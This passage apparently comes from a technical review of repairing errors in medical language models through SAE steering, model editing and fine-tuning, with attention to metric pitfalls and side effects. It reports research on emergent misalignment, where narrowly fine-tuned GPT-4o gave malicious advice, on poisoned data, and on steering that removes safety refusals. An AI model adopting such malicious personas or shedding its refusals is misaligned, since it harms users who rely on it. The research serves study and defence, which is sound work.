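On MIMIC-CXR, steering reduced missed findings by 654 but added 1,112 false findings, and total errors rose by 635. On IU-Xray, it reduced missed findings by more and added far fewer false ones, so total errors fell by 713.

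### How a score can rise while errors increase

GREEN divides the findings that match the radiologist's report by those matches plus the errors:

GREEN = matches ÷ (matches + errors)

Suppose a report has three matches and seven errors, for a score of 3/10, or 0.30. If steering recovers a missing finding, the report has four matches and six errors, and the score rises to 0.40. If steering also adds three false findings, the report has nine errors, two more than it started with, but its score of 4/13, or 0.31, is still slightly higher than the original.

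The lower a model's original GREEN score, the more false findings it takes to cancel one recovered finding. The number is 1 ÷ the original score. The paper puts the weight of a recovered finding at roughly twice that of a false one, which is right for a score of about 0.5, but at RadVLM's score of 0.277 it takes 3.6 false findings to cancel one recovered finding. Steering reduced missing findings by 654 and added 1,352 false findings and errors of location or severity, about two for each finding recovered, so the score rose. The same exchange would have lowered the score of a model that started well above 0.5.

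Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, calling it "an error redistribution, not a free lunch". They argue that the steered model writes more complete reports, and that missing a collapsed lung is worse than mentioning a harmless variation. A hospital that wanted fewer false findings could lower the steering strength. They also take improvements in several other automatic scores for RadVLM on MIMIC-CXR as evidence that the gain is real.

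Those other scores are less independent than they seem, because two of them, RadGraph and RadCliQ, also penalise omissions more than additions, according to the paper's appendix. The CheXbert score, which checks a report for 14 labels, rose for RadVLM on MIMIC-CXR but fell for LLaVA-Rad. On IU-Xray, it fell for RadVLM from 49.2% to 47.0%.

The researchers attribute many of the added false findings to repetition and stock phrases. Their evidence comes from reports written without steering, and the feature they link to repetition was active in only 43 of 9,951 reports. The error counts include only mistakes that GREEN classified as clinically significant. In one IU-Xray example, the original report was correct about a slightly enlarged heart, and the steered report added a compressed vertebra that the radiologist had not described. In another, the steered report included a dialysis catheter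 that the original had missed.

Whether fewer omissions are worth more false findings depends on how the hospital uses the reports. A radiologist who reviews every image could delete the false findings, and so might prefer the draft with fewer omissions. The same draft would be more dangerous if nobody checked it. No radiologist judged the steered reports in this study.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues don't recommend steering as a replacement for fine-tuning, which they say gives larger gains. But finding and testing the features took about 27 hours of GPU time, compared with about 350 for reinforcement learning on a similar model, and engineers can see which features they have changed. Features worth boosting had similar effects on errors in all three models, but the effects of features worth suppressing differed, so engineers would need to find those again for each model.

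### Why did the two studies come out differently?

The choice of features is probably a large part of the answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues kept features that changed the number of errors, whereas Basu and colleagues kept features that were more active on hazards. *AXBENCH* had already found that good detectors can be poor for steering. Choosing features with clear meanings isn't reliable either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 autoencoders on three models and found only a weak rank correlation (about 0.30) between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered.

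An earlier study, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), steered MAIRA-2, another model that writes X-ray reports, without a causal screen. It chose features mainly because their descriptions were accurate. Even with the most precise feature, only 11.3% of reports changed as intended without any other change. More often, steering changed something else. One feature was active when a report mentioned telephoning a doctor with urgent findings, and boosting it added a collapsed lung to a report that had ruled one out. These tests inserted or removed concepts and did not try to correct errors, but they show possible side effects of steering.

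Autoencoder quality also matters, though the radiology autoencoders were not especially large. They were trained on at most about 1.5 million activations per layer, and more than three quarters of the features at the steered layers never became active. The text was narrow and repetitive, which may have made it easier to describe with few features. Steering at four layers also worked better than steering at one.

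Even a well-trained autoencoder doesn't guarantee a repair. Ahsan and Wallace used Google's public autoencoders for Gemma 2 to reduce the influence of a patient's race. They first had to relabel the features for medical text, since one labelled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements. In a simple task, the smaller model generated descriptions of fictional patients with cocaine abuse, and 88% were Black. Clamping one race feature to zero reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%.

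The result changed when the models had to make decisions about a described patient, usually from a hospital note. Ahsan and Wallace clamped seven to nine race features to zero, but the difference in decisions between otherwise identical Black and white patients stayed the same in three of five tests and shrank only slightly in the other two. Clamping at five layers didn't help. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, although it overcorrected in the cocaine abuse test. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. A clinic that wanted its model to ignore a relative's reassurance could face the same difficulty.

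Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had an easier target because they could use any feature that reduced errors, whatever it meant, and because a radiology report contains many findings that can each improve or worsen the score. A triage decision is usually a single yes or no, so an intervention can move the model towards the right answer without correcting any errors. The two studies' results therefore differ partly because they measured success differently. By total errors, the radiology method made RadVLM worse on one of its two collections.

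Neither study shows how well carefully chosen features would correct missed emergencies. To find out, engineers would need to screen features from a good autoencoder by their effect on triage decisions, then test the best ones on new messages, most of them harmless. The radiology result also lacks a comparison with random features. It would also be useful to compare steering with a prompt asking RadVLM for a more thorough report, which might likewise reduce missing findings but add false ones, with almost no effort.

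## Have edits and fine-tuning corrected real errors, and do the corrections generalise?

Most tests of model editing don't test whether it can correct errors. CounterFact, for example, replaces true facts with false ones, which shows whether a method can change an answer but not whether it can fix a wrong one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods on questions that models had got wrong. The methods succeeded on 38.5% of them on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. The evidence for fine-tuning comes mostly from models that write X-ray reports. Training has improved these reports in general but has not targeted a specific known error.

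### Correcting wrong answers to ordinary questions

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from three public question sets, one of which contains questions that people typed into Google. Of the 19,249 questions, 771 are about health and medicine. The researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and kept the questions each model got wrong, more than 10,000 per model. For each of these questions, they edited a fresh copy of the model and asked again, so the success rate is the share of wrong answers that editing corrected.

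The figure of 38.5% is an average over six methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, and their results differed widely. The fine-tuning method FT-M corrected 61.1% of the errors, ROME 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. MEND, which trains a second network to predict the change to the weights, corrected 33.3%. WISE and GRACE, which store corrections in an added memory and leave the original weights unchanged, corrected 21.6% and 1.2%. Without those two, the average is 52.0%. On the newer Llama-3-8B, ROME corrected 69.1% of the errors, and 57.0% of the answers were right when the researchers rephrased the question. Good methods can therefore correct more than half of simple factual errors, at least when the errors are corrected one at a time.

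### Why earlier scores were so high

Yang and colleagues found four flaws in the usual tests of model editing. One is that researchers asked the edited model the same bare question they had used for the edit, whereas a real system usually adds instructions. Another is teacher forcing, which replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model continues, and so can hide a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", each name is one token, and the model would have written "Wilhelm Wien". The test program replaces "Wien" with "Conrad", and the model may then supply "Röntgen".

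The usual score is the share of tokens that match, so this answer would score two thirds even though the model would have named the wrong physicist. The program also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid anything the model would have written next.

The researchers removed the flaws one after another on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes above it.

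| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add an instruction to the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Let the model write its own answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Have a language model judge the answer as a whole | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Let the model decide where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Teacher forcing inflated the scores by 8 to 14 percentage points, and the cut-off inflated them by 18 to 23. Edited models often kept generating text after the answer. Some repeated the answer over and over, and others added something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model gave the expected "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

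The judge had instructions to mark repeated answers as wrong, so some of these failures contain the right answer but repeat it. A nurse could ignore a repeated drug name, but would find it harder to spot a false sentence after correct advice about the drug.

### Many corrections to the same model

A clinic needs all its corrections in one model, and results were much worse in that setting. After 1,000 successive edits on QAEdit, the average success rate across methods and models was 9.3%. FT-M answered 40.5% of the corrected questions correctly, while ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on every model. The paper describes 9.3% as the average without FT-M, but its results give that figure only when FT-M is included. The other methods averaged about 3%.

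Batching the corrections didn't solve the problem. MEMIT did best on Llama-3-8B with all 1,000 in one batch, but neither it nor FT-M reached 30% at any batch size. Unlike LocFT-BF's runs, these never revisited earlier corrections. But LocFT-BF's near-perfect scores came from standard editing facts, so they don't show how it would do on QAEdit's real errors.

### Medical errors and new clinical scenarios

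In medicine, a correction is useful only if it also works for patients whose cases differ from the original question. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested whether corrections generalise in this way, using MedEditBench, a benchmark based on two sets of medical exam questions. The larger set, MedMCQA, comes from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and has four options per question.

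The researchers selected questions separately for each model. They first asked each question with a reference explanation and discarded those the model still got wrong, since the explanation might not support the official answer. They then asked the remaining questions without the explanation and kept the wrong answers as errors to correct. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, used the same explanations to write new clinical scenarios, and the researchers kept only those the tested model got wrong. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote questions on other topics, and the researchers kept only those the tested model got right. Before editing, the tested model therefore scored 0% on the errors and the new scenarios and 100% on the other topics.

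Chen and colleagues tried six methods on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They called the score on the original errors *efficacy*, the score on new scenarios *generalisation* and the score on the other topics *retention*. In the standard approach, the edit teaches the model only the correct answer, such as the name of a stain. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, after one edit at a time:

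| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

Even on the very questions used for the edits, all three methods left more than half of the errors in place.

### How many corrections could be luck?

Some of these corrections may be due to chance rather than the edit's content. The model had got every question in the set wrong before the edit, so any right answer afterwards counts as a correction. If an edit taught the model nothing and disrupted it so badly that it picked one of the four options at random, it would still score 25% on average. If the edit only stopped the model from choosing its old answer, and it picked at random from the other three, it would average 33%.

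ROME's 29.6% on new scenarios lies between these two figures, if the scenarios also have four options. The published percentages fit a set of about 160 questions. On a set that size, guessing would match or beat ROME's score about one time in nine. Its efficacy of 32.7% is hardly better evidence that the model learned the correct answers. LoRA's scores are harder to explain by guessing.

The retention score suggests that the ROME-edited model wasn't guessing on everything. If it guessed on a share *g* of all questions and otherwise kept its old answer, retention would be:

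1 − 0.75*g* = 0.616

This gives *g* = 0.51, and guessing on 51% of the new scenarios would correct only 13% of them. But a model is probably less certain of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the same disturbance could change a larger share of the wrong ones.

Asking the questions again could also change answers, even without an edit. Chen and colleagues shuffled the exam questions' answer options after editing and had the model write out its reasoning before it answered. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a single ROME edit to Llama-3-8B preserved 92% of unrelated answers, so the edit alone is unlikely to have caused the fall to 61.6% in Chen and colleagues' test.

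Two controls would distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could ask the unedited model the same questions again in the new format, and they could edit an unrelated fact into the model and count how many errors disappear. The scores of 0% and 100% before editing can't serve as a control because they result from the selection.

### Teaching the explanation with the answer

Chen and colleagues argue that a model can memorise a bare answer but can do little reasoning with it. One of their questions is about the stain for granular dystrophy, a corneal disease. A standard edit links that question to the answer "Masson trichrome". An explanation would add that the disease leaves deposits in the cornea and that the stain turns them bright red, which could help the model answer a differently worded case.

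They therefore gave the model the question, the correct answer and a reference text, had it write a step-by-step explanation, and used that explanation as the target of the edit. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, this improved both efficacy and generalisation for all three methods:

| Method | Efficacy, answer → explanation | Generalisation, answer → explanation | Retention, answer → explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
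| LoRA | 46.6% → 66.5% | 41.6% → 50.3% | 70.8% → 70.8% |
| ROME | 32.7% → 52.8% | 29.6% → 44.7% | 61.6% → 66.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% → 58.4% | 31.2% → 36.6% | 86.7% → 78.9% |

The often-quoted improvement of "up to 11.3%" is in percentage points, averaged over the six methods and three measures on LLaMA-3.2-3B. The equivalent gain on LLaMA-3.1-8B was 7.7 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from having any explanation at all. Editing in the reference text itself raised ROME's generalisation to 40.3%, most of the way to the 44.7% it reached with the model's own explanation.

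The improvement on new scenarios disappeared when the model had to answer immediately. In that test, LoRA, ROME and AlphaEdit with explanations as the target corrected 62% to 65% of the original errors but only 23% to 28% of the new scenarios, about the rate expected from guessing. So the edited models had learned the answers to particular questions and did better on new cases only if they could reason in writing first. Part of that advantage may come from practice, since the explanations had the same step-by-step form as the answers in the main test. The unedited model might also have solved some of the new scenarios by reasoning in writing.

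Successive edits weakened the corrections here too. LoRA was the best method for single edits on this model and question set, but its score fell to almost zero after 50 to 100 edits. MEMIT's score also declined quickly, while AlphaEdit kept a moderate score after 100 edits. The decline was slower with explanations than with bare answers. LoRA's drop is weak evidence about fine-tuning on all the errors together, because the researchers trained it on one correction after another.

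### Reasoning from a corrected fact

Newer models seem better at using an edited fact in their reasoning. Ye and colleagues edited facts into chat models and asked questions that required combining the new fact with one the model already had. Older tests usually had the model complete an unfinished sentence, which gave it little chance to recall one fact and then reason from it. When the questions were worded as an ordinary user would ask them, Qwen3.5-9B edited with ROME scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact, up from 6.4 before editing. Another language model assigned the scores, which closely matched human ratings.

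Most answers received either full marks (56.7%) or none (24.2%). Among the right answers, 81.3% worked through the steps in order. MEMIT's score rose with the model's general ability, from about 47 on a model with half a billion parameters to about 61 on Qwen3.5-9B.

This is encouraging for the patient in late pregnancy who mentions only a painkiller's brand name, because a capable model might identify the drug and apply the corrected fact about it. But the edits in this study inserted false facts rather than correcting real errors, and a model that failed to use the new fact in a quarter of cases would still need a safeguard.

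Medical models that read images have done less well. In *MedMKEB*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited answers about 6,987 medical images, again replacing right answers with wrong ones. Fine-tuning the last layer of the language model in HuatuoGPT-Vision changed every target answer, but the model answered only 25.6% of related questions in line with the change. Across all methods and six models, this share ranged from 1.3% to 62.4%. The best results came from general models. Xu and colleagues suggest that medical models overfit during specialist training and so adapt less well to new questions.

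### Fine-tuning models that write X-ray reports

Radiology has an advantage for fine-tuning because hospitals already hold a radiologist's report for each X-ray. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used these reports to create preference pairs without new labels from radiologists. For each X-ray, the model wrote four reports, and an automatic metric scored them against the radiologist's. The highest- and lowest-scoring reports became the better and worse answers for preference training. *CheXalign* used 80,000 X-ray cases for CheXagent (8 billion parameters) and 148,000 for the newer CheXagent-2 (3 billion).

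Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, used rewards instead. They first produced a new version of RadVLM through supervised training of an 8-billion-parameter model on more than a million examples, using 64 GPUs. In the reinforcement stage, the model wrote eight reports for each of about 154,000 X-ray prompts, or 1.2 million in all. The reward was RadCliQ, a score that combines similarity of wording with agreement on clinical findings. They also applied the reinforcement stage directly to Qwen3-VL, a general model without the specialist training.

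| Model | Training | GREEN | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | Preference pairs | 24.9% → 32.5% | 50.9% → 54.1% |
| CheXagent-2 | Preference pairs | 32.6% → 38.7% | 57.8% → 59.7% |
| RadVLM | Reinforcement learning | 29.1% → 32.7% | 49.0% → 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | Reinforcement learning | 21.9% → 25.8% | 35.3% → 47.4% |

All these results are for MIMIC-CXR test cases, and the preference pairs are those chosen with GREEN. Reinforcement learning alone brought Qwen3-VL's CheXbert score close to RadVLM's score after training on its million examples. RadVLM's GREEN score rose by 3.6 points, compared with 1.1 points from SAE steering in the study by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the models in the two studies started from different scores.

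*Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) describes training a medical model with 4 billion parameters on a single GPU, rather than 64, for the simpler task of labelling chest X-rays. The model was trained with supervised learning, then reinforcement learning.

### Did the reports contain fewer errors?

Training can raise an automatic score in ways that don't help patients. When Hein and colleagues used GREEN to choose the training settings as well as the pairs, CheXagent's reports grew from an average of 56 words to 140, mostly through repetition, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58. Choosing the settings with a version of GREEN that penalises extra length brought the average down to 69 words.

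Gundersen and colleagues had the opposite problem with one reward, RadGraph-F1, which measures overlap in clinical terms and their relations. Using it led to very short reports, and no other score improved. A clinic that rewarded its model for a triage score could have similar problems, so it would have to read the replies as well as count the right decisions.

GREEN can also rise while the total number of errors rises, as it did when researchers steered RadVLM. CheXbert's F1 score has the same weakness. It is calculated as:

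F1 = 2 × correct labels ÷ (2 × correct labels + false labels + missed labels)

At a score of 49%, a model that finds one more abnormality can add three false ones without lowering its score, so the gains in the table don't show that total errors fell. A radiologist's review of three of Hein and colleagues' cases provides some direct evidence. In one, CheXagent-2 had missed small collections of fluid around both lungs and wrongly described parts of the lungs as clear. The version trained with preference pairs corrected both errors.

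Hein and colleagues also tested whether the improvement carried over to a different group of patients. The training cases came from an emergency department, while the second test set, CheXpert Plus, came from inpatient and outpatient centres. CheXagent's GREEN score rose by 7.4 points on CheXpert Plus and 7.6 on MIMIC-CXR. With the penalty for extra length, the gains fell to 2.0 and 4.5 points respectively. Another training method, which labels each report as good or bad, generalised better, with gains of 6.4 and 7.5 points on the same measure.

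Neither project set out to remove one known error, such as missing a collapsed lung, so an average improvement doesn't show whether that error has gone. To find out, a hospital would need to collect X-rays on which the model makes the mistake, keep some out of the training data, and count how many of those the trained model gets right. The training set would also need to be a realistic size, since a clinic with 80 missed emergencies has about a thousandth of the cases used to train CheXagent.

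### Comparing repairs on the same errors

Several studies compare editing with fine-tuning, but they disagree about which is better. On single QAEdit errors, FT-M slightly outperformed ROME on Llama-2-7B-chat (61.1% against 58.5%), while ROME did better on Llama-3-8B (69.1% against 56.0%). After 1,000 successive corrections, FT-M outperformed ROME by a wide margin on all three models. LoRA beat ROME on single medical errors in LLaMA-3.1-8B. In Ye and colleagues' reasoning test, ROME beat fine-tuning on Qwen3.5-9B by 65.8 to 49.6, and by much more on two older models.

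Each study used a different form of fine-tuning, and none of these comparisons made repeated passes over a full set of errors. They also left out clamping and steering. Basu and colleagues tested clamping and steering on missed hazards, but did not try editing or fine-tuning. ROME corrected 69% of Llama-3-8B's trivia errors, and the steering vector corrected 24% of Qwen's missed hazards, but these results don't establish which is the better repair for triage because the models, errors and scoring were all different.

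## What else changes when the error is fixed?

A model that flags emergencies may also explain test results, reassure anxious patients and refuse dangerous requests, using the same weights for all of them. Fixing one behaviour can therefore change the others, and a test set of emergencies won't show those changes. Steering tends to change many behaviours slightly. The damage from fine-tuning and editing varies much more, depending on the training data, the settings and the number of edits.

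### How steering one behaviour changes others

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, taking the initiative and admitting uncertainty, and measured how steering each one affected the rest. They used three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they calculated a difference-of-means steering vector and applied it at five strengths. The model answered each of 96 prompts four times at each strength. The prompts ranged from coding problems to complaints from angry customers.

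Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to show how each score changed as the steering got stronger. They then filled in a table, the cross-effect matrix, with one entry for each pair of behaviours:

*Δᵢⱼ* = *wᵢ* × (average slope of behaviour *j*'s score when steering behaviour *i*)

Here *wᵢ* is the range of strengths over which the model still wrote normal text. A positive entry means steering behaviour *i* increases behaviour *j*. Each matrix required about 128,000 answers.

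Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the steering vectors reliably changed their target behaviour. For these vectors, 33% to 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model's activations doesn't by itself explain the side effects.

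A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Answers became either more elaborate, with more initiative and deeper explanations, or terser. Answer length explained at most 19% of the effects. None of the behaviours were medical, but steering a clinic's model towards urgency could plausibly have a similar effect. If replies became more elaborate, a patient might overlook the sentence about going to hospital.

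### Predicting side effects

Steering towards one behaviour often affects a second behaviour differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two steering vectors point in similar directions, cannot predict this difference because it is the same whichever vector comes first.

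In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. A symmetric score predicts the same sign for both effects, so it gets one wrong in each of these pairs. The best similarity score that Ong and colleagues tried explained only 23% of the variation in side effects.

Their own forecast allows for asymmetry by using two directions for each behaviour. One is the steering vector *v*, which produces the behaviour, and the other is a probe *r*, which recognises it in ordinary text. A matrix *W*, also learned from ordinary text, estimates what a change at the steering layer will look like a few layers later. The predicted effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is:

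*M̂ᵢⱼ* = (*Wvᵢ*) · *rⱼ*

Suppose *W* leaves every vector unchanged. Thoroughness has the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5), and admitting uncertainty has the steering vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). Steering towards thoroughness changes the uncertainty score by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = +0.5. Steering towards admitting uncertainty changes the thoroughness score by (0, 1) · (1, −0.5) = −0.5. The two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, so a reader who looked only at that would wrongly conclude that steering towards one trait doesn't affect the other's score.

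For the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecast needed only about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model, but it was worse at predicting the size of an effect. Ranking behaviours by how much other steering vectors had changed them identified the largest effects more accurately.

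A clinic could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but it would still have to run the tests, because 22% to 32% of those predictions had the wrong sign. The scores may also be unreliable. A second language model agreed closely with the first, but human raters reproduced its ordering on only four of fifteen behaviours.

### How much of the change is harmful?

Side effects can be improvements as well as harms. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured both in *SteeringSafety*, using five steering methods on three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to make fewer false or unsupported statements, to show less bias, and to stop refusing harmful requests. The last goal tested how easily steering can undo safety training.

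They call the overall size of the side effects *entanglement*. It is the root mean square change in score across the tests that the steering did not target:

Entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

If three such scores change by 0, +3 and −4 points, entanglement is √(25/3), or about 2.9 points. Squaring removes the signs, so the researchers also calculated what share of the sum of squares came from harmful changes. In this example, that share is 16/25, or 64%.

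Across all the experiments, the harmful share was 84.3%. Only 515 of the 990 changes were harmful, so the harmful ones must have been larger on average than the beneficial ones. The 84.3% includes the experiments that deliberately removed refusals, which had the largest side effects. Steering against false statements or bias is closer to a repair, but the harmful share was still 52% to 93%, depending on the group of tests.

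Some of the side effects were hard to predict. Steering models away from contradicting a supplied text moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. Moral judgement and social behaviours, such as flattering the user, generally changed most. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, so a clinic that tested only its model's general ability would have missed most of the harm.

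Two safeguards helped. The standard procedure rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, and entanglement often more than doubled without this filter. Conditional steering, which acts only on prompts similar to the target cases, usually gave a better balance between the intended change and the side effects. It worked poorly for bias because those prompts resembled ordinary ones, so the steering came on too often. Conditional steering could have the same problem in a clinic, since patients often describe emergencies in ordinary words.

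An early test of feature clamping showed that a strong intervention can do a lot of damage. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Phi-3 Mini that was active when the model refused harmful requests. They clamped it to a high value to make the model refuse more of them.

| Feature value | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge | School mathematics |
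|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not clamped | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The model never refused a knowledge or mathematics question, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. Raising the value from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful prompts by about 5 percentage points but lowered the mathematics score by 34. A system prompt about safety was less effective (the model refused 69.5% of harmful prompts), but it left general knowledge almost unchanged at 68.0%. The filter in *SteeringSafety* would probably have rejected settings this strong, which may be why reasoning was so much less affected there.

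### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks missing from the new training data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. They trained some on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and others with reinforcement learning. As the reinforcement-learning versions improved at the new task, their scores on six other tests stayed almost the same. The supervised versions reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more on the other tests.

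The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. The researchers measured this distance by the KL divergence:

KL = Σ *p₀*(*y*) log(*p₀*(*y*) ÷ *p*(*y*))

Here *p₀*(*y*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *y*, and *p*(*y*) is the trained model's. In the language models, this distance accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting.

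Suppose a patient needs emergency care, and the clinic's model has a 30% chance of answering "go to the emergency department", a 10% chance of answering "call 911" and a 60% chance of giving a wrong reply. Reinforcement learning that rewards both good replies might raise their probabilities to 67.5% and 22.5%, keeping the three-to-one ratio. The divergence from the original model is 0.75. Supervised training in which the target reply is always "call 911" might change them to 5% and 85%. The model is again right 90% of the time, but the divergence is 1.40.

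Supervised training can avoid this if the examples are close to what the model would have written anyway. In a small experiment on images of digits, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's original answers. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They attributed this to training on answers the model writes as it learns. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most of their tests. Supervised training on answers the model had written beforehand still caused forgetting, but collecting fresh answers before each pass through the data reduced it substantially. The clinic could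 do this by having the model write several replies to each missed emergency, keeping the ones a nurse approves, and repeating the process before each pass.

Newer results suggest that poorly chosen settings caused much of the forgetting in supervised training. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. On the tool-use task, lower values of both left Qwen 2.5 7B about 1 percentage point worse at the new skill but preserved 9 points on other abilities. They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen supervised training cause the most forgetting, and found settings that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

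Questions from the US bar exam were an exception. With the settings that gave the best balance, supervised training raised exam scores by 23.3 points and lowered scores on other abilities by 9.9. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answers, and a copy that has seen the correct answer guides its training. This method raised exam scores by 26.7 points and lowered the other scores by 5.4. Learning from its own answers may therefore still help a model with some kinds of material.

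The easiest precaution for the clinic is to choose training settings by testing the model's old abilities as well as the new one. These tests should include written replies, because most of the forgetting that Joshi and colleagues saw was in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or a refusal, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. The clinic doesn't need many tests, since three (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine.

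### Broad misbehaviour from narrow bad examples

Fine-tuning can also teach a model harmful behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrongly answered questions from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

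Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Training on correct answers did not cause it, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than absurd ones. Using reinforcement learning to reward another OpenAI model for inaccurate advice had a similar effect.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features, out of about 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each one. Ten had a particularly strong effect on misbehaviour. The strongest of these was active on text by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

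They suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters during its original training. The fine-tuning rewards wrong advice, and strengthening one of these characters makes such advice more likely, along with the character's other habits.

Later work supports this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified persona directions before any harmful training and used random directions as a control. Finding the directions beforehand makes it less likely that they are a by-product of that training.

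The misbehaviour was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code and trained it for 35 steps, with four correct examples per step. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% after training on secure code and to 0.5% after training on correct health advice. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Similarly, if a clinic's model became misaligned by learning bad medical advice, training it on general good examples might stop the malicious answers but leave some of the bad advice.

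### Mistakes in the repair set

The examples a clinic uses for fine-tuning will probably include some mistakes, especially if a language model inferred the labels from clinicians' replies. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by mixing correct health answers with subtly wrong ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong. When 5% were wrong, the toxic persona feature was more active, but the model showed no misbehaviour in their tests.

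These percentages aren't safe limits. Wang and colleagues point out that much smaller fractions have changed a model's behaviour in research on deliberately poisoned data. However, their own wrong answers were written by a model on purpose, and a clinic's honest mistakes may be less dangerous. Training on ordinary human writing caused broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become somewhat incoherent. Nobody in these studies tested a repair set with typical labelling errors.

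A few wrong labels are more likely to make the model misjudge urgency than to make it malicious. Clinicians should still check the examples before training, starting with those that tell a patient to wait. After training, engineers should ask the model some questions unrelated to medicine and, if they have an SAE, check whether persona features have become more active.

### Damage from model editing

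Engineers can't judge an edit's side effects by the number of weights it changes, because changing a few weights can have broad effects. Wang and colleagues cite work that produced emergent misalignment with only a rank-one LoRA on a single matrix, an update of the same form as a ROME edit. That training used harmful examples, so the result doesn't show that correcting a fact would also cause misalignment.

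General ability tests can miss many of an edit's side effects. *KLOD* found that LocFT-BF left average ability intact but changed many unrelated predictions. A stable average can also hide losses within the test itself. Suppose a model answers 57 of 100 questions correctly before editing. If the edits break 10 of those answers and fix 10 wrong ones, the score is still 57, but the disruption rate, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, is 18%.

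Damage also builds up with repeated edits, as in the collapse after 1,000 successive corrections. A single edit can do some harm too, although the change of question format may explain much of the low retention in MedEditBench.

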